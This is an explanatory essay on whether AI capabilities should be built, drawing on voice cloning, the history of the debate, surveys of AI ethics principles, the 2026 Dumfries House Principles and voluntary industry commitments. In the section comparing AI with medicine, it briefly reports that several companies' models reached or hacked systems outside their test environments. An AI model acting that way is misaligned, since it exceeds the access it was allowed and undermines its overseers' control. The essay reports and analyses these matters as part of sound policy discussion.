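# Responsible AI principles and the question whether a capability that can be built should be built

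## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI principle is a published general statement of what developers or users of artificial intelligence should aim at, respect or avoid. A typical one is "AI systems should be safe." Companies, governments and research groups have issued hundreds of them, mostly in the past ten years. Most concern how to make a system: how to keep it secure, how to treat people's data, and who should answer for it when it fails. Few help with the earlier decision of whether to make the system at all. People argued over that decision long before the lists of principles appeared, and the arguments apply to small programs as well as very powerful ones.

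A first example is voice cloning, in which a program takes a short recording of somebody speaking and then reads out any text in that person's voice. OpenAI built one such program, Voice Engine, in late 2022. It needs a single 15-second sample, according to OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), and some newer programs need about three seconds. Doctors used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using the audio from a school project video. Criminals have also used voice cloning for fraud. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reported on one such case and included a voice researcher's explanation that a familiar voice lowers people's defences.

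### Four decisions about one capability

A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone has used it. OpenAI's Voice Engine, for example, can read text aloud in a stock voice and can also copy a stranger's voice. In March 2024, OpenAI was already selling the stock voices to software developers while holding back the cloning. Asking whether Voice Engine should exist therefore makes little sense without saying which capability is in dispute.

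A single capability involves at least four decisions, usually made by different people. The first is whether to research it, which means finding out whether and how a machine could do it. The second is whether to build it. This stage, called development, covers designing and training a system before anyone outside the developer uses it. The third is whether to deploy the system, which means making it available for real use, to selected users or to the public. The fourth is which uses to permit, which a legislator, a regulator or the developer itself decides.

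In machine learning, research is hard to separate from development, because the usual way to find out whether a model can do something is to train one that does it. *VALL-E 2* (2024), for example, describes Microsoft's voice-cloning system as "purely a research project", with no plans to put it into a product or open it to the public, but the researchers already had a working cloner when they wrote that. The decision to do research is easier to separate from the decision to build when someone studies how listeners recognise a voice, or how to detect a fake one, without training a better cloner.

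Deployment, by contrast, can vary in scale. OpenAI began private tests of Voice Engine with a few partners in late 2023, and those tests count as deployment because the partners were using cloned voices in their own work. In March 2024 the company said it would preview the technology but not release it widely. By October 2026 it was offering voices made from recordings, but only to eligible customers. The speaker had to record a fixed sentence of consent, the sample had to match the voice in that recording, and an organisation could make at most 20 such voices.

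Rules on use can leave the first three decisions unrestricted. In February 2024 the FCC, the US telephone and broadcasting regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on automated calls. Telemarketers may still use them with the prior written consent of the person they call, as Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains. The agency's headline, which called such voices in robocalls illegal, therefore slightly overstates the ruling. The ruling does not stop a company from training a voice-cloning model or a hospital from using one.

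An argument against one of these decisions need not count against the others. The kidnapping fraud is a conclusive reason to forbid that use, and a fairly strong reason not to give cloning tools to anonymous strangers. It is a weak reason against research, because people who want to detect cloned speech need examples of it. Likewise, if a developer trains a cloner on recordings it took without asking, the speakers have a complaint about how the developer built the system, even if every later user is a patient who has lost her voice.

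The decisions affect one another in practice, most clearly when a developer releases a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes it work. Anyone who has the file can run the model privately, so a developer that publishes it loses most of its control over later uses. Qwen3-TTS, a speech model that can clone voices, was released under a permissive open licence. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the larger version is a 4.54-gigabyte download and that a free web page lets visitors try the cloning in a browser. Deciding to deploy such a model comes close to deciding to allow every use that the law cannot reach, so a critic who objects only to certain uses also has a reason to object to this form of release.

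A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in early 2023 but no longer is. Much of the debate about whether to build concerns these models, partly because one training run produces many capabilities together, including some that the developer did not plan, which makes it hard to decline just one in advance. The question also applies to smaller models. OpenAI called Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model, a small model, so a rule that covered only frontier models would miss it.

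### How to build and whether to build

Asking how to build something well takes the project as given, while asking whether to build it leaves "no" as a possible answer. The two questions are easy to confuse because a long and serious discussion of how to build something can feel like a discussion of whether to build it.

*Alania-2* (2026), a technical report on a Turkish speech system that clones voices, is an example of careful work on the first question. Users must state that they have the speaker's consent. For the higher-quality "professional" clones, the speaker must also read a text live, and the system checks that the voices match. The developers delete uploaded recordings seven days after training and do not release the model's weights. They acknowledge that nobody verifies the speaker for an "instant" clone, so the user's statement of consent is the only barrier to misuse. They also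 acknowledge that the audio carries no watermark (a hidden signal that would identify it as synthetic).

People who ask only how to build will see those gaps as a list of things to fix, while people who ask whether to build may wonder why the instant clones are offered before the fixes are made, or whether a checked version would be worth having if an unchecked one is bound to follow. The two questions are still related, since good safeguards are a reason to go ahead and the failure of every known safeguard is a reason to stop.

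The order in which a company takes up the two questions also matters. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI said that its small tests and the public discussion would help it decide "whether and how" to offer voice cloning widely. Unlike many product announcements, this one left room for a refusal, but only a refusal to deploy widely. OpenAI had built the model more than a year earlier.

### Three kinds of moral reason

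People who agree on all the facts about a capability can still disagree about whether to build it, because they count different things as reasons. Moral philosophers commonly distinguish three kinds of reasons.

Some reasons for or against building a capability concern its consequences, including who will be better or worse off, by how much, and how likely that is. Voice cloning can give a patient her voice back, and it can also make a parent believe that kidnappers have her daughter. A person who reasons only from consequences will accept some harm for a large enough benefit.

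Other reasons concern duties and rights, meaning what people owe one another regardless of the overall consequences. Suppose a charity clones an actor's voice without asking, uses it in an appeal, and raises a great deal of money. The actor never finds out and loses no work. Many people would still say the charity wronged the actor, despite the good consequences, because the voice was not the charity's to use. Consent rules can rest on either kind of reason. If the point of consent is to prevent fraud, a developer could drop the rule once it had better protection against fraud, but not if the point is that people have a claim over their own voices.

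Other reasons concern the values or character an activity expresses. Suppose a service lets a widower talk every day with a machine that speaks in his late wife's voice. She agreed to it before she died, he knows exactly what it is, and he says it comforts him. Some people will still object that the service treats a marriage as something a company can keep supplying. They are judging the practice itself and the character of people who would make a business of it. Such reasons are the hardest to state precisely, and critics suspect that they are often mere distaste. But they explain objections that remain after concerns about harm and consent are resolved, so leaving them out would be a mistake.

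### Expected value

Arguments from consequences have to deal with uncertain outcomes, and the standard tool for this is expected value. To calculate it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

Take a firm that is thinking of releasing a cloning tool (the figures are invented). It puts the chance that its safeguards will hold at 90 per cent, and in that case the tool does $10 million worth of good. It sees a 10 per cent chance that they will fail, and in that case fraud leaves people $60 million worse off overall. In millions of dollars, the expected value of release is

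0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−60) = 9 − 6 = +3.

If the firm assigns a value of zero to holding the tool back, the calculation favours release. If the chance of failure is 20 per cent instead, the sum becomes 8 − 12 = −4, and the same reasoning favours holding back. The two options are equal at a failure chance of one in seven, about 14 per cent. A firm will seldom have good enough evidence about an unreleased product to tell 10 per cent from 20, so the conclusion often depends on a guess about that chance. The zero is also a guess, since patients who could have used the tool are worse off without it.

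The sum also leaves out who gains and who loses. In it, a dollar of benefit to the tool's users cancels a dollar lost by victims of fraud, who never agreed to the trade-off. Someone who thinks in terms of rights will object to this no matter how accurate the probabilities are.

### A short history of the question

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), when machines that could learn from experience did little more than play checkers and chess. One checkers program learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener argued that such machines act faster than people can follow, so human criticism may come long after it could have done any good. He gave the example of a bottle factory instructed to maximise production, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before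 he learns that he should have stopped it. Much of this is advice on how to build. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they should be very sure that they have given it the purpose they really want. The argument also applies to whether to build, because the time to refuse is before anyone switches the machine on. Wiener ended by rejecting as naive the assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

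Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, separated "can" from "ought" more sharply in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) recounts his view that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, such as judging court cases, even if computers can do them.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, applied the question to research itself in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Wired, 2000). He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so that one accident or attack could spread without limit. Nuclear weapons need rare materials, whereas these technologies might need little more than knowledge, which people can copy freely. Joy considered building defences but concluded that they would be about as dangerous as the threat. The only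 alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy cited as a precedent the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention extended to other countries. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect. Biological weapons were largely a military matter, while companies were developing the new technologies for sale, and inspectors would find it much harder to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. Joy also drew on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. Its scientists had feared that Hitler would get the weapon first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered, and Joy thought momentum was the most likely reason. If he was right, a good reason to build something can stop applying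 while the work continues.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had helped to alarm Joy, replied within months. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the developments were inevitable and that the sensible response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. His reply in effect replaces Joy's question of whether to build with the question of how to build. The case for this change depends largely on whether the developments really are inevitable.

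The next two decades mostly produced guidelines. In January 2017 researchers met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, and drew up 23 principles for AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) mostly concern how to develop AI well, although one is that humans should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to machines. Technology companies, national governments and international bodies then published many similar documents.

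The same institute has since gone back to asking whether to build. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. In September 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly every mental task. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The letter drew more than 31,000 signatures and the statement more than 106,000.

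## What published AI principles say and what they leave out

The documents that companies, governments and international bodies have published since the Asilomar meeting range from a single web page to more than a hundred pages, but the same few types of statement recur in them: values, requirements on systems, prohibitions and procedures. These types differ considerably in how much they help someone decide whether to build something.

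### Four kinds of statement

A value is something good that AI should respect or promote. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. The first is inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. A value like this can count both for and against the same project. Voice cloning, for example, improves some people's well-being and harms other people's, and the principle contains no method for weighing the two.

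A requirement on systems is a property that a system must have. The OECD's fourth principle, for example, is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives. Read strictly, this rules out building any system that nobody can make safe, but most readers take it as an instruction to engineers. The 2024 update added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. That allows for abandoning a system, but only once it exists.

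In 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which says that nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance. Social scoring means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse according to the rating. A prohibition like this can settle a case by itself, once people agree that the case falls under it.

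A procedure is a step that people must take whatever the result. The UNESCO Recommendation also contains a procedure, the ethical impact assessment, in which an organisation identifies a system's benefits and risks and plans how to prevent or monitor the harms. Whether such a step can stop a project depends on who carries it out and what they can do with a bad result. If the team that wants to launch a product also assesses it, and nobody has the authority to reject it, the assessment will probably produce a list of fixes.

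### What surveys of the documents can show

Several research teams have collected these documents and counted the principles in them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched the web and existing lists of guidelines until April 2019 and found 84 documents. They sorted the ethical terms by hand under eleven principles. No principle appears in all 84 documents, but five appear in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or the duty not to cause harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Sustainability appears in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

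These counts are good evidence that the same words recur, but weaker evidence of agreement, as Jobin and colleagues stressed. Documents that call for responsibility assign it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Some guidance is to avoid harm regardless of the benefits, and some is to weigh risks against benefits, but a count of documents that mention harm doesn't distinguish between the two. The difference is large when a firm is deciding whether to build something. A firm that sees a 10 per cent chance of its voice-cloning safeguards failing could not release the product under the first rule, but could under the second if the benefits were big enough.

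There are also fewer independent opinions than documents. The 84 documents include three reports by one research group, the AI Now Institute, and two versions of the same guidelines from the engineering association IEEE. Governments borrow from one another too. The list of principles in Brazil's national AI strategy, which appears in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles*, repeats the headings of the OECD's 2019 principles almost word for word. A survey that included both would count two documents in agreement, although the principles were negotiated only once.

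The 84 documents are also limited geographically. The United States and the United Kingdom produced more than a third of them, and no African or South American country appears except through international bodies. The team read only European languages, and its list includes no documents from Chinese issuers.

Corrêa and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for this in *Worldwide AI Ethics* by looking for texts from Asia, Latin America and Africa. They read 200 documents from 37 countries, published between 2014 and 2022. According to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*, 66 per cent of the documents still came from North America and Western Europe, and less than 4.5 per cent came from South America, Africa and Oceania combined. The most common principles were nearly the same as before. Labour rights appeared in 19.5 per cent of the documents, truthfulness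 in 8.5 per cent and the rights of children and adolescents in 6 per cent.

Corrêa and colleagues also classed 96 per cent of the documents as normative, meaning that they described values people should consider. Only 2 per cent recommended practical methods, and 4.5 per cent proposed legally binding rules. Voluntary documents can also contain prohibitions, as UNESCO's does, so the last figure is not a count of prohibitions.

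Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls (2019) wanted a short common list of principles. According to Dotan's *The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles* (2021), they took six prominent documents, drew on the four principles commonly used in medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice), and found the same four themes. They added a fifth, explicability, which roughly means that people should be able to understand how a system works and know who answers for it. Six documents cannot show how widely people hold these principles. Because the researchers started with the medical principles, the good fit may also show mainly that those principles are broad.

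AI principles borrowed from medicine leave out a question that doctors and patients face every day, which is whether to intervene at all. A doctor may decide that not treating is best, and a patient may refuse treatment. The people an AI system will affect seldom get a comparable chance to refuse before a company builds it.

Dotan compared five surveys, including Fjeld and colleagues' (2020) survey of 36 documents and Hagendorff's (2020) survey of 22. The table shows their results beside those from the surveys of 84 and 200 documents.

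| Documents surveyed | Transparency | Fairness or justice | Accountability or responsibility | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 (2019) | 87% | 81% | 71% | 56% |
| 36 (2020) | 94% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| 22 (2020) | 73% | 82% | 77% | 82% |
| 200 (2023) | 82.5% | 75.5% | 67% | 68.5% |

Privacy appears in 56 to 97 per cent of documents, depending on the survey, and fairness appears in every document in only one survey. The teams chose different documents and defined their categories differently, so all four rows can be accurate. Dotan concluded that researchers are unlikely to find a single core set of principles, and that a survey of the surveys would have the same problem. Principles also differ by the type of institution that wrote them. In a keyword search of 27 sets of principles, Zeng and colleagues (2019) found that companies mentioned privacy and security less than other institutions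 did, and that governments mentioned accountability less. Dotan suggested that these may be the topics each finds sensitive.

A more recent survey, *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026), covers 45 national declarations and 9 international ones from 2017 to 2025. One researcher recorded which principles each declaration listed. The survey reports "universal adoption", at 100 per cent, of societal well-being, fairness, accountability and privacy. That figure appears to be the share of world regions where more than half of the declarations include the principle. If so, a principle could score 100 per cent even if many countries leave it out. The survey also merged "do no harm" and "social and environmental benefits" into broad categories of well-being. This is reasonable for comparing countries, but it hides the fact that doing no harm can be a reason not to build a capability, while providing benefits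 is usually a reason to build one.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest prominent statement came out on 4 December 2026. King Charles III had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, a Scottish estate, in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, then ran confidential talks on a text and published the result. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings. In paraphrase they are:

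1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Caution at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility, and those who hold it should have to answer for it.
5. Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest.
6. The principles cover physical machines as well as software.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
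8. People should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly.
9. AI can and should create more fulfilling work that supports human dignity.
10. AI can and should improve education for young and disadvantaged people.

Most of these are values, and the seventh is a requirement on systems. The first is a claim about what AI does for the world, and anyone who accepts it already accepts that people should keep building AI in general. The second comes closest to the question of whether to build a particular system, but the caution in its heading could mean more tests, a slower release or no system at all.

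The text under the headings is more specific. In *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, Faisal (2026) reports that decisions to kill or convict someone, or to deny a person care or freedom, must stay with a human. This prohibits handing certain decisions to AI, much like the prohibition Weizenbaum proposed for court cases. A company could still build a system that recommends verdicts, as long as a judge decides.

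Press accounts differ on what the technology companies agreed to. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC for the claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft are signatories. "Participants" is the better word, because the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers to participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, among others, and does not mention signing. Faisal adds that the five-page document has no list of signatories. George Osborne of OpenAI said that "we welcome" the principles, which is less than a promise to follow them. A company that signs a text accepts all of it, while one whose staff only took part in the talks can later say that it never agreed to a particular sentence.

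Some reports also overstated the fifth principle. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), summarised it as a rule that humans must always be in control, but its heading concerns accountability. A company can accept blame for what a system did even if it could not have stopped the system in time, and Wiener worried in 1960 that people would often be too late to do so.

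The Ditchley Foundation acknowledged that the principles do not prescribe a system of regulation or resolve every philosophical question, such as what AI's "ultimate form" should be. Leaving such questions open omits a good part of the argument over whether to build the most powerful systems. LaCasse reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the launch that people should build AI as a tool for science and progress, and not as an "unaccountable, fully autonomous, or conscious entity". None of the ten headings goes as far as naming a kind of AI that should not be built.

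South Korea was revising its national AI principles in the same year, for the first time in six years. The science ministry published a first draft in May and received 116 written comments. It presented a second draft at a public debate on 14 August, with the final version due later that month. *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점* (최, 2026) reports that the second draft has three values (human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humankind) and seven principles: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusion, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. The ministry made accountability a separate principle in response to comments on the May draft.

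Neither text is legally binding, though South Korea also has a binding AI law. The Korean list resembles those in the surveys. The Dumfries House list is less typical because it has separate headings for work and education but none for privacy. That fits what Zeng and colleagues found about company documents, but a single case is weak evidence, and governments, academics and charities also helped draft the list.

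Both texts assume that AI will go ahead. A Korean official said that the country must ease the public's worries before it can make good use of AI. Those worries might also be a reason to use less AI in some places. Jobin and colleagues found a few documents whose drafters were uneasy about such reassurance, because trust in AI can reduce scrutiny of its developers.

### Is better building the only option on offer?

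Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark (2019) criticised this assumption more generally in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*. They examined a small group of prominent statements on ethical AI to see what the drafters took for granted and which questions that made hard to ask. They found that the drafters treated building AI better as the only ethical path. The drafters saw ethical problems as matters of design and implementation for experts to solve, so they hardly raised the possibility of not building a system.

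Most of the 84 documents in the 2019 survey by Jobin and colleagues mention that people can use AI for harm as well as good, or imply that some damage may be unavoidable. The usual advice, as the survey summarises it, is to assess the risks, reduce them, and make clear who is liable. The summary does not include declining to build, which would be another response to unavoidable damage.

The criticism is too strong, though, if applied to all published principles. The clearest counterexample is UNESCO's Recommendation, adopted nearly three years after Greene, Hoffmann and Stark published. It prohibits two uses and also requires people to justify using an AI system at all. The system must be appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim, must not violate the Recommendation's basic values, and must suit its context and rest on sound science. Suppose a school wants cameras that detect bored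 pupils from their faces. The school would have to show that the aim is legitimate, that asking the teacher would not work just as well, and that boredom can be read from a face. If it fails to show any of these, it should not use the cameras, however well they are made.

Older examples include the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, which a civil-society coalition called The Public Voice issued in 2018. They prohibit governments from giving citizens a general-purpose score. They also require evaluating a system's purpose, benefits and risks before deploying it, and shutting it down if human control is no longer possible. Google's 2018 principles listed applications that the company would not pursue, but it dropped the list in 2025. In its Charter, also from 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence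 first, and to help it instead. OpenAI would then give up its own project, but the rival would still build the system.

Nearly all of these provisions concern use or deployment. UNESCO prohibits using AI for mass surveillance, but a developer could train a face-recognition model and sell it for unlocking phones without violating that prohibition. The duty to justify a system falls on whoever chooses to use it, so the school has to justify its cameras, but the supplier doesn't have to explain why it made them. The criticism holds up fairly well if it is amended to say that drafters of principles sometimes tell people not to use a system but much more rarely tell anyone not to develop one.

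It is hard to say how rarely published AI principles include prohibitions or a duty to justify a system. Neither the eleven categories that Jobin and colleagues used nor the themes that Fjeld and Hagendorff identified cover such rules, so their counts don't show which documents contain them. Extending UNESCO's test to development would take little new wording. Before training a voice cloner, a company would have to state the aim that justifies it and explain why a system limited to stock voices would not be enough.

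## Whether principles change what is built

A statement of principles can influence what people build even if it never mentions whether something should be built. An engineer might cite it when refusing a task, or a manager might cancel a project that would look bad beside the company's published values. The evidence so far suggests this is uncommon unless somebody enforces the principles.

### The comparison with medicine

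In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) made the best-known argument for doubting that principles change what is built. He accepted that AI principles closely resemble the four principles of medical ethics, but thought the resemblance was falsely reassuring. He argued that principles work in medicine because the profession has common aims, a long history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability, and that AI development lacks all four. Some of these gaps have narrowed since 2019.

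Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. The executives of an AI company owe their main fiduciary duty to its shareholders, so when a principle conflicts with revenue, the people making the decision still generally have no comparable duty to those the system will affect. AI companies can evidently agree on some aims, since six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on AI safety, on 29 September 2026. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

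Mittelstadt's claim about professional history is more dated. Many of medicine's norms came from its worst failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Mittelstadt wrote that AI had experienced no comparable moment. In 2026, however, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. Under the accord they later signed, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A failure thus became a written norm within months. But the norm is voluntary, whereas the American response to Tuskegee included an act of Congress.

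Methods have improved too, though unevenly. Before an engineer can follow a principle such as fairness, someone has to turn it into a specific requirement, and people can reasonably dispute every step. Hospitals have ethics committees, professional boards and past cases to help settle such disputes. In 2019, people had tried the equivalent methods for AI mostly in universities. Companies now regularly use at least one method, red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and Anthropic had done this for every area of risk named in their 2023 promises to the US government. But red-teaming finds faults in a system that already exists, so it is little help to a company deciding whether to build one.

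AI development still differs most from medicine in accountability. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise and face a malpractice claim. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the main professional bodies in computing, can expel a member, but that person can continue writing software. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, beginning with products such as face recognition for the police.

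The law has since become stricter in some places. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some systems and imposes extra duties on others. The United States has mostly relied on persuasion. An executive order of June 2026 lets national security agencies examine the most cyber-capable models early, but companies take part voluntarily and the government cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In October the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Companies can withdraw their own promises, as Google did with its list of excluded applications and Anthropic did with part of its safety policy.

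### Ethics washing

Luke Munn went further than Mittelstadt in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022). He called AI principles meaningless, because people cannot agree on their terms or apply them; isolated, because industry and computing courses largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because nothing happens to those who break them. He also considered them a dangerous distraction that takes money and effort away from more useful work, such as auditing systems.

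A related charge is ethics washing, which *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, defines as using ethical language to deflect criticism without substantive change. The charge is partly about motive, which outsiders can rarely establish, and partly about effects. On effects, Mittelstadt claimed that companies' public commitments to principles give policymakers a reason not to regulate. Events in 2026 are consistent with this claim but don't prove it. President Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, but he had resisted new safety rules before anyone signed it.

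Defenders of principles can reply that even a vague principle gives other people a standard to hold a company to. Suppose a company has published the principle that people should control their own voices, and a journalist finds that it trained a voice cloner on recordings it took without asking. The journalist can report a broken promise as well as an objectionable act, and the company's staff can quote the principle to their managers. This also answers part of Munn's argument, because the auditors he would prefer to fund need a standard to audit against.

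The reply holds only if the company has adopted the principle, so it matters whether the companies at Dumfries House signed the text or merely joined the talks. Somebody outside the company must also be willing to work out what the principle requires and check whether the company complies. Without such people, Munn's description is about right.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

Principles might also more directly change the minds of the people who read them. The ACM has had a code of ethics since 1972 and describes it as a basis for ethical decision making. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

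Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that strong ethical standards were central to the company's culture. They told the rest that the ACM code was central to it, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas and, for each one, chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Seven of the dilemmas came from questions on a programmers' forum, about topics such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. The other four came from an earlier study of business students.

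The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when they left out students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the page with the company's description.

One vignette was close to a decision about whether to build. It resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's pollution only while regulators were testing it. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 chose to write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. A memorable case may therefore influence people more than a general code does, although students who follow the news may differ from their classmates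 in other ways.

The null result is weaker evidence than it appears. The groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. On the vignette about user data, 28 per cent of the students who saw the code chose the first option, against 44 per cent of those who did not, and even this gap was not statistically significant. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment tested whether a written code adds anything to a general appeal. Participants had no job or project at stake in their answers.

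Earlier research on codes in other fields has had mixed results. Several studies that McNamara and colleagues cite found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, while others, including the study of business students, found no effect. A meta-analysis that Mittelstadt describes found that the mere existence of a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. This probably explains why the results differ.

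A code of ethics might not change whether a tool is built, even if it persuaded every developer, because developers seldom make that decision. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) classes whether to develop a tool at all as a question of business ethics, outside the developer's own responsibility. Evidence about companies is therefore more relevant than evidence about developers.

### Promises to the White House

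In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights from theft. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

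Wang and colleagues checked how well the 16 companies had kept these promises. They broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for evidence in material each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time and resolved their disagreements with their colleagues.

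The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Every company had described what its models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. The scoring was generous in places. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed the indicators on watermarking such content, and Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

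The scores can't show whether the commitments changed anything. That would take a comparison with the same companies before 2023, or with similar companies that made no promises. The scoring supports the defence of vague principles, since four researchers turned a loosely worded three-page document into a public ranking. But they had to decide what "protecting children" meant, and a company with a low score faced no penalty.

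None of the eight commitments is a promise to leave something unbuilt. The closest is the general duty to make sure products are safe before releasing them, which concerns deployment. One commitment is to develop frontier systems for problems such as climate change and cancer.

The 2026 accord has the same limitation but is more specific about supervision. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it, although the government's December statement lists SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI. According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

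- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

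The accord originally had no dates. At a meeting on 3 December 2026, the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for the technical controls. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

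The dates and outside auditors are an improvement on 2023, when nobody was assigned to check. The accord also covers training, so an auditor could in principle find a serious problem before a model is finished. But the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and outsiders will learn the findings only if someone publishes them. Wang and colleagues had recommended commitments that the public could verify.

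### Why organisations drop AI systems

Examining why projects stopped is a more direct way to find out whether ethical concerns stop them than looking at promises. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) take this approach. They distinguish non-development, an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, its decision to stop building or using one. Neither is good or bad in itself. A hospital protects its patients by cancelling an unreliable diagnostic tool, but not by cancelling a reliable one because it ran out of money.

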